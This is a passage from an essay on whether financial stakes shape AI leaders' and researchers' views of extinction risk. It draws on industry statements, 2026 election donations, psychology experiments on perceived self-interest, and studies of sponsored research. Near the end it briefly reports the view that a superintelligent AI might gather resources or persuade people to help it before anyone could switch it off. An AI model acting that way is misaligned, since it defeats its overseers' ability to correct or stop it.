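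Suspicion of paid opinion is also hard to apply evenly. If a salary makes a safety researcher's views suspect, a share of a fund's profits does the same to a venture capitalist's, and an observer who discounted both would have few people left to listen to. Andreessen does not seem to have changed his mind. In January 2026 his firm re-released an interview about the essay, The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

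### Why most of the largest companies play the danger down

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, the richest companies should use it most. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, so he collected what their leaders had said about extinction risk.

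Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company who had said outright that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI that kills everyone overhyped. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation and didn't answer the question. Huang told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. However, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai named losing control of AI as a possible downside.

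Lovely also noted that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. His comparison is good evidence that the industry as a whole did not invent extinction risk to sell products or avoid regulation. It is weaker evidence against the theory that particular companies gain from the warnings, because companies of different sizes have different incentives.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and one company's warning cuts that spending by 2%. The warning also moves one percentage point of the market to that company, because its models now sound more powerful and its managers more responsible. A newcomer with 5% of the market goes from $5 billion in sales to 6% of $98 billion, or $5.9 billion. An incumbent with 60% goes from $60 billion to 61% of $98 billion, or $59.8 billion. In this example, only companies with less than about 49% of the market gain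 by warning. A chipmaker that supplies nearly everyone gains no share, so it loses 2% of its sales.

Size can't be the whole explanation, since many small AI companies issue no warnings. Business models also matter, because rules against openly releasing powerful models would hurt a company that gives its models away more than a laboratory that sells access to a closed one. A reader of Lovely's article made a related point about Microsoft, citing a paper on open AI. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub argued that governments should not regulate open-source AI, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued that developers should not openly release models above a certain capability level. Microsoft could benefit from both arguments, so Nadella's calm tone doesn't show that his company had nothing to gain from talk of extinction.

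Lovely found that Altman and Amodei had become more optimistic as their companies grew. He attributed this mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that their views might really have changed. He thought what founders said ten years earlier was probably closer to their real opinions. But both men called for a slower pace in September 2026, when their companies were larger than ever, so growth alone can't have determined what they said.

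### Yampolskiy's case that stakes bias sceptics

Stakes can also distort the judgement of honest people. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveys why people reject warnings about AI and includes conflict of interest among the causes. He argues that people whose careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. They also have reason to fear, he argues, that a small concession could lead to costly safety work, then a moratorium, and perhaps a permanent ban. He compares them to tobacco companies that denied that smoking causes cancer, and to oil companies that rejected concerns about global warming "despite knowing better".

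The comparison covers both deliberate deception and sincere but convenient reasoning, which call for different evidence. Internal documents could prove that companies knew better and deceived the public, but no comparable document has shown that Huang, Zuckerberg, Andreessen or LeCun privately believes what he denies. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is about sincere people who reason their way towards convenient conclusions. Researchers could test it much as they could test the influence of Moskovitz's grants, by asking people for their p(doom) before and after they join or leave the industry.

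Even without such a study, individual cases show that a stake is neither necessary nor sufficient for scepticism. Attack of the Fanboy lists Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell alongside LeCun among researchers who doubt that uncontrollable superintelligence is near, and Marcus is one of the AI companies' most persistent critics. Amodei, Musk and Tallinn warn about extinction despite their enormous stakes. Yampolskiy's argument could still hold on average, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it.

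Yampolskiy has built his career on studying AI's dangers, so Andreessen could discount his opinion as easily as Yampolskiy discounts Andreessen's. Discounting either man's opinion doesn't change the arguments for or against the risk. Yampolskiy calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and spends most of his paper classifying their objections.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Political donations look like better evidence than shares, because a donor chooses them freely and can profit from them only through policy. In 2025 and 2026 the industry gave much more than before, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

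| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient campaigns for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | The same |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Donald Trump |
| Meta | Four super PACs | $65 million, of which it took back $25 million | Candidates friendly to AI |
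| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | The same |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that it wanted a "smart national regulatory framework" that would create jobs and help America beat China. Its advertisements often discussed the economy or immigration without mentioning AI, a tactic that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024.

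Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns shares worth nearly $30 billion. Before 2025, he had never given more than $5,400 to a political campaign. He said his donations served OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", and that he wanted to help politicians who supported AI even though it was unpopular, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI said the gifts were personal and did not represent its position.

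On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) explained the first gift by saying that large sums were flowing to groups that opposed AI safeguards and that time to get policy right was running out. It said the policies it wanted were not self-serving, since they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and it supported export controls on AI chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors as well as serve national security.

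Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of that total to Anthropic. But Anthropic made its second gift after June, so the total must have passed $100 million and Anthropic's share was probably closer to 40%.

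Anthropic says the group can't use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that receives money for public education can spend its other donations on campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had presented the first donation as support for candidates. Amodei's personal $1 million donation had no such restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

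Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue.

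After that race, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Donors can give to near-certain winners to gain access to them, without caring much what they think about AI. Among competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who received $4.8 million in support and lost.

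### Why donations reveal policy more clearly than belief

Like Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates, these gifts show fairly clearly which rules the donors prefer. They show much less about what the donors believe about AI risk, because support for a law also depends on what the donor expects it to do. One donor to Leading the Future might put the chance of extinction at 1% and think state laws are a waste of money. Another might put it at 30% and fear that a patchwork of state laws would slow American laboratories and let a less careful Chinese laboratory win. A donor to Public First might consider extinction absurd but worry about cyberattacks, or about chatbots that harm children. Public First's donors probably worry more about extinction on average, but a donation is weak evidence of what any one donor believes.

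The size of these donations is weak evidence of the donors' views on AI risk. If Brockman's $25 million raised the value of his OpenAI shares by 0.1%, he would come out ahead by $5 million. A self-interested shareholder with no strong view about AI's dangers could therefore make the same gift as someone who sincerely thought fast American development was best for humanity. Amodei's $1 million is an even smaller fraction of his fortune. A lack of donations is just as hard to interpret. Huang is the bluntest of the four sceptics, yet Nvidia has no political action committee of its own.

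Donors can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Brockman had pledged Leading the Future a second $25 million, but in autumn 2026 he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more because the group had become "so much of a distraction", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, who wants stricter AI laws, took this as proof that public pressure was working. In July and August 2026, Meta's super PACs returned $25 million to the company, and a spokesperson described the refunds only as "adjustments".

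## How well people read motives from money

Jensen Huang says that executives who warn about AI must have ulterior motives, and Marc Andreessen says that professional safety researchers make their living from doom. Both men explain other people's opinions mainly by money. Psychologists have tested this habit on students and online volunteers since the 1990s and found that most people share it and rely on it too much.

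### Guessing what moves other people

In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood for free and whether they would for $15. The blog Experimental History reports that 63% said they would do it for free and 73% for $15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students guessed that 32% of their peers would do it for free and 62% for $15. They expected payment to raise the share of willing donors by 30 percentage points, while their own answers differed by about 10.

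Miller and Ratner's sample was small, but Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, replicated two of Miller and Ratner's studies with about 800 Americans and 800 Britons. In one, participants overestimated the effect of payment by a little under 0.6 standard deviations in each country, which psychologists would call a medium-sized error. In the other, participants guessed how far smokers and non-smokers would differ over smoking rules, and overestimated the gap by even more. That result is closer to the AI debate, because it concerns the link between people's interests and the policies they support.

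These studies compare guesses about others with what people say about themselves, and people flatter themselves. Only about 3% of people give blood, so many of the 63% who said they would give probably would not have. Field experiments suggest that rewards matter more than the students admitted. According to Medical Xpress (2013), advertising a $5 gift card made past donors 26% more likely to give, and a $10 card made them 52% more likely. Miller and Ratner's students implied that $15 would raise their own giving by about 16% and other people's by 94%. The rewards, people and decade differ between the studies, but the field results suggest that people overestimate how much money influences others and underestimate how much it influences them. This is a reason to be cautious about claims by critics that AI founders are motivated only by money, and about claims by founders that money does not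 motivate them.

Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, found the same pattern in judgements about work. He asked 74 business students to rank eight reasons for doing a job, including pay, job security and learning new things, and then to predict how customer service staff at Citibank would rank them. Only 22% of the students put an external reward such as pay or security first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the staff would. The staff ranked pay seventh out of eight.

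Heath offered the students $10 for accurate predictions. About half expected to win, but 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else thought as they did, 62% would have won. They did much better at predicting their own classmates. Heath thinks this is because outsiders can easily see a salary but not someone's interest in the work, while the person doing the job gets used to the salary and stops noticing it.

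If Heath is right, AI founders are particularly easy to misread. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026, so the rough value of Dario Amodei's holding is much easier to find out than how worried he is about AI. Few commentators know him well enough to judge him as the students judged their classmates. The comparison has limits, since nobody in Heath's study stood to gain billions of dollars, and even if people overrate money as a motive on average, it may still drive a particular founder.

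People may also make themselves look more self-interested than they are. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures expect people to act on self-interest, so people speak as though they care more about money than they do. An executive might then defend a safety decision to investors as good for business even if conscience was the stronger reason. Critics think this research defines self-interest too narrowly. ProSocial World argues that self-interest does shape political opinions if the definition includes conflicts over group loyalties and ways of life as well as money. For an AI founder, a broad definition would include status, influence and the wish to have been right.

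### Good deeds that pay

Observers are especially hard on people who profit from doing good. In *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014), some participants read about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter only to impress a woman who worked there, and others read that he did the same at a coffee shop. The first group rated him as less moral than the second group did. A third group read both versions and rated the two men about equally, which suggests that the harsher judgement depends on seeing only one case.

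Newman and Cain think people compare an act with mixed motives to a purely generous one, but don't compare a selfish act to a generous one. To test this, they described a shop owner who spent millions on either charity or advertising, in both cases to attract customers. Participants preferred the advertiser. But they preferred the donor when reminded that the donor could have bought advertising, or that the advertiser could have given to charity. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated this experiment with 501 Americans and found a larger effect.

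*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) argues that people are punishing false claims to credit. In its version of the volunteering story, the penalty disappeared when the man admitted his motive to the woman at the start.

| Experiment | Rating of the person whose good deed served himself | Rating of the person who was only selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and Cain, volunteering | 4.75 | 5.62 |
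| Alcala and colleagues, donation or advertising | 5.28 | 6.76 |
| The same, with a reminder of the alternative | 6.56 | 5.58 |
| Hafenbrädl, volunteering | 4.63 | 5.33 |
| The same, with the motive admitted | 5.07 | 5.09 |

The ratings run from 1 to 9, and higher is better.

If these results hold for AI, an executive who sells the technology and warns about it will attract more hostility than one who only sells it. That may partly explain why Anthropic faces accusations of hypocrisy that Nvidia mostly escapes. The equivalent of Newman and Cain's reminder would be that Anthropic's founders could have promised to give away nothing. A pollster could test the prediction by describing two executives with identical shareholdings, only one of whom warns the public.

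Hafenbrädl's findings about openness also fit some reactions to technology figures. Jaan Tallinn has said plainly that he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on safety. Sam Altman told senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, and critics who later learned of his indirect interest felt that he had taken credit for purer motives than he had.

Publicity seems to make matters worse. In another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, a resort owner cleaned up a beach to attract tourists. Participants rated him 6.98 if he kept quiet about it and 6.53 if he advertised it. This is a problem for a company that wants to show it is careful, because a costly signal works only if other people know about it.

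The experiments can't show whether observers detect motives accurately, because participants learned the motive from the story, whereas the motives of AI founders are in dispute. They do show that a mixed motive provokes more condemnation than a selfish one, which could lead people to treat any financial stake as proof of bad faith.

That reaction can also cost a charity money. Newman and Cain asked some participants to imagine running a charity and to choose between two fundraisers, one of whom raised more money but took a larger fee. On average, they gave up $173,470 in donations to avoid the one with the larger fee, compared with $59,090 for participants who imagined running a company that needed investors. An AI safety group that refuses money from Anthropic's shareholders may have a good reason, such as keeping its independence, but the experiment suggests that some of its reluctance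 would be distaste.

### When a stake changes what people believe

There is good evidence that stakes affect people's judgments, even though people overrate self-interest as an explanation. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One volunteer played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for accuracy. The motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the drivers'.

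When the volunteers learned which side they were on only after reading the file, they failed to settle 6% of the time, compared with 28% when they knew beforehand. Having a stake seems to have affected how they took in the evidence. This is a reason to give more weight to views people formed before they had anything to gain, such as Altman's 2015 warning, which came before OpenAI existed.

Babcock and Loewenstein also found that telling volunteers about the bias made no difference, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced it. An AI founder could apply this by publishing the strongest argument that their company makes the world more dangerous. Amodei has partly done so by conceding that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

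In *Wishful Thinking*, a 2011 working paper, the economist Guy Mayraz showed volunteers charts of past prices and paid them for accurately predicting a later price. Some also received a payment that rose with the price, and others a payment that fell with it. Those who would gain from high prices predicted higher prices than those who would gain from low ones. A cautious person would have leaned the other way, to earn the accuracy bonus if the price moved against them. Paying more for accuracy didn't shrink the bias, which suggests that the volunteers believed their forecasts. The bias was smaller for charts that left less uncertainty about the later price.

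AI risk leaves far more room for doubt than a price chart, and no one pays founders for estimating it accurately. Mayraz's result therefore suggests that people who will become rich if AI goes well tend to underestimate the danger, as bankers seem to have done when they bought houses before the 2008 crash. Amodei and Elon Musk nevertheless put p(doom) at 10% or more. They may be unusually resistant to wishful thinking, or their estimates might be even higher without their financial stakes. They may also want to be building something enormously important, which would push their estimates up.

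Laboratory experiments use tiny stakes and last an hour, but medical research offers evidence about large commercial interests. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on sponsorship for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies, and drew favourable conclusions about 34% more often. If 60% of other studies reported favourable results, about 76% of manufacturer-funded studies would.

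The usual checks on research quality did not explain the difference. A company can influence results without falsifying anything, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. This evidence applies most directly to the safety tests that AI companies run on their own models, where the company also chooses the test, the comparison and what to publish. It is a reason to want outside evaluators even when the company's staff are honest. It is much less relevant to a founder's personal estimate of extinction risk, which isn't the result of a study.

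### Technology money in AI ethics

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. They found funding information for 33 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, and 19 of them (58%) had received money from these companies at some point in their careers. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to classify.

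That figure measures how many people took the money. It doesn't show whether the money changed their opinions, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. In their data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money, also 58%, so the companies do not appear to have singled out ethicists. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, as it could with Dustin Moskovitz's grants to AI safety groups.

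Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, and note that the public knows what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits exposed internal documents. They mainly argue that companies can influence academics without intending to. Researchers who apply for a company's grants have a reason to choose questions that suit the company, and people who spend years around one view of a problem tend to absorb it.

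The tobacco industry's research council shows how a funder can mislead the public even if every paper it pays for is accurate. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers. It refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

AI founders usually provide the money in this relationship, and their own exposure comes from the people around them. They hear mostly from employees who chose to join the company and investors who chose to back it, and both groups have reasons to think building AI is a good idea.

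### Sincere people with slanted judgement

A financial stake can distort a belief that someone sincerely holds, though most arguments about AI executives are about whether they are sincere or cynical. The volunteers who predicted high prices because they would profit from them weren't lying. Small distortions can also add up. For example, a founder and a neutral outsider might both start by putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Over several years they see ten worrying findings, each of which should double the odds of catastrophe, and ten reassuring ones, each of which should halve them.

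| Person | How they treat the evidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Counts every finding in full | 20% |
| Founder | Lets each worrying finding multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 2 | 8% |
| Campaigner whose career depends on the danger | Lets each reassuring finding divide the odds by 1.8 instead of 2 | 42% |

All three say only what they believe, and none would notice such a small error in judging a single finding. The same process could make Huang too calm and Roman Yampolskiy too alarmed, though the example is not evidence that it has.

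Private documents, such as the emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, can show that someone is lying about their beliefs, but they can't show whether a sincere belief is biased, because biased and unbiased believers would write the same emails.

This kind of bias may most affect a founder's view of rivals. If a founder's unbiased estimate would be that their company raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 21%, an error of only two percentage points would lead them to conclude that it lowers the risk to 19%. They would then see a reason to build the company when they should have seen a reason not to. The error is easy to make because the estimate depends on how careless the founder thinks competitors would be.

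Experiments on convenient beliefs about other people have had mixed results, however. A prominent 2015 study reported that people think worse of others when doing so excuses their own selfishness. Researchers who later repeated it with a larger sample did not find the effect, and if anything their participants erred in the opposite direction. Founders may well be right that their rivals would be less careful, and this research gives only weak grounds for assuming that they have talked themselves into that belief.

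### Arguments and the people who make them

A speaker's motives matter more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Most people can't check Jacob Coxon's claim that executives express greater fears in private than to the press, so his honesty and interests matter a great deal. Estimates such as Huang's 0% or Amodei's 10–25% are also testimony unless they come with reasons. Listeners can examine the steps of an argument, though. If its premises are true and its conclusion follows, it is sound even if the person making it is paid to do so and doesn't believe it.

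In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, seven academics examine three arguments, setting out each as numbered premises and a conclusion. They say it hardly matters who put an argument forward. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but a reader who distrusts that connection can still check each premise.

One argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Some of its supporters say that the people raising the alarm also invest in AI companies. The seven academics reply that people with no such interest also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and that executives in the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down risks. They add that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks, which one would not expect if concern about distant danger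 were displacing concern about present harm. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that talk of extinction has bad effects, not that extinction is unlikely.

Another argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can cause the worst harm. People could decline to build it, refuse it control of weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious people using it. His change of mind doesn't affect the strength of his 2016 argument.

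The seven academics think the later chances are unreliable, because a system far more intelligent than people might acquire resources or persuade someone to help it before anyone could act. That leaves the chances before anyone builds such a system. Whether humanity would use them depends partly on whether companies with billions of dollars at stake would be willing to stop. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is evidence on that question, and so are the sums that donors have spent opposing AI laws. A person's financial stake can therefore help show how dangerous the AI race is, even though it can't show whether that person's arguments about the technology are correct.

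A speaker's motive is also a reason to look for what they have left out. Someone with an interest in the outcome can make several sound arguments and omit the one that points the other way, just as the tobacco council could publish accurate papers on pet birds. Readers of a company's safety case can look up the missing argument if it is public, but not if it rests on the company's unpublished test results. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could find some of those results, so readers would have less need to guess at the company's motives.
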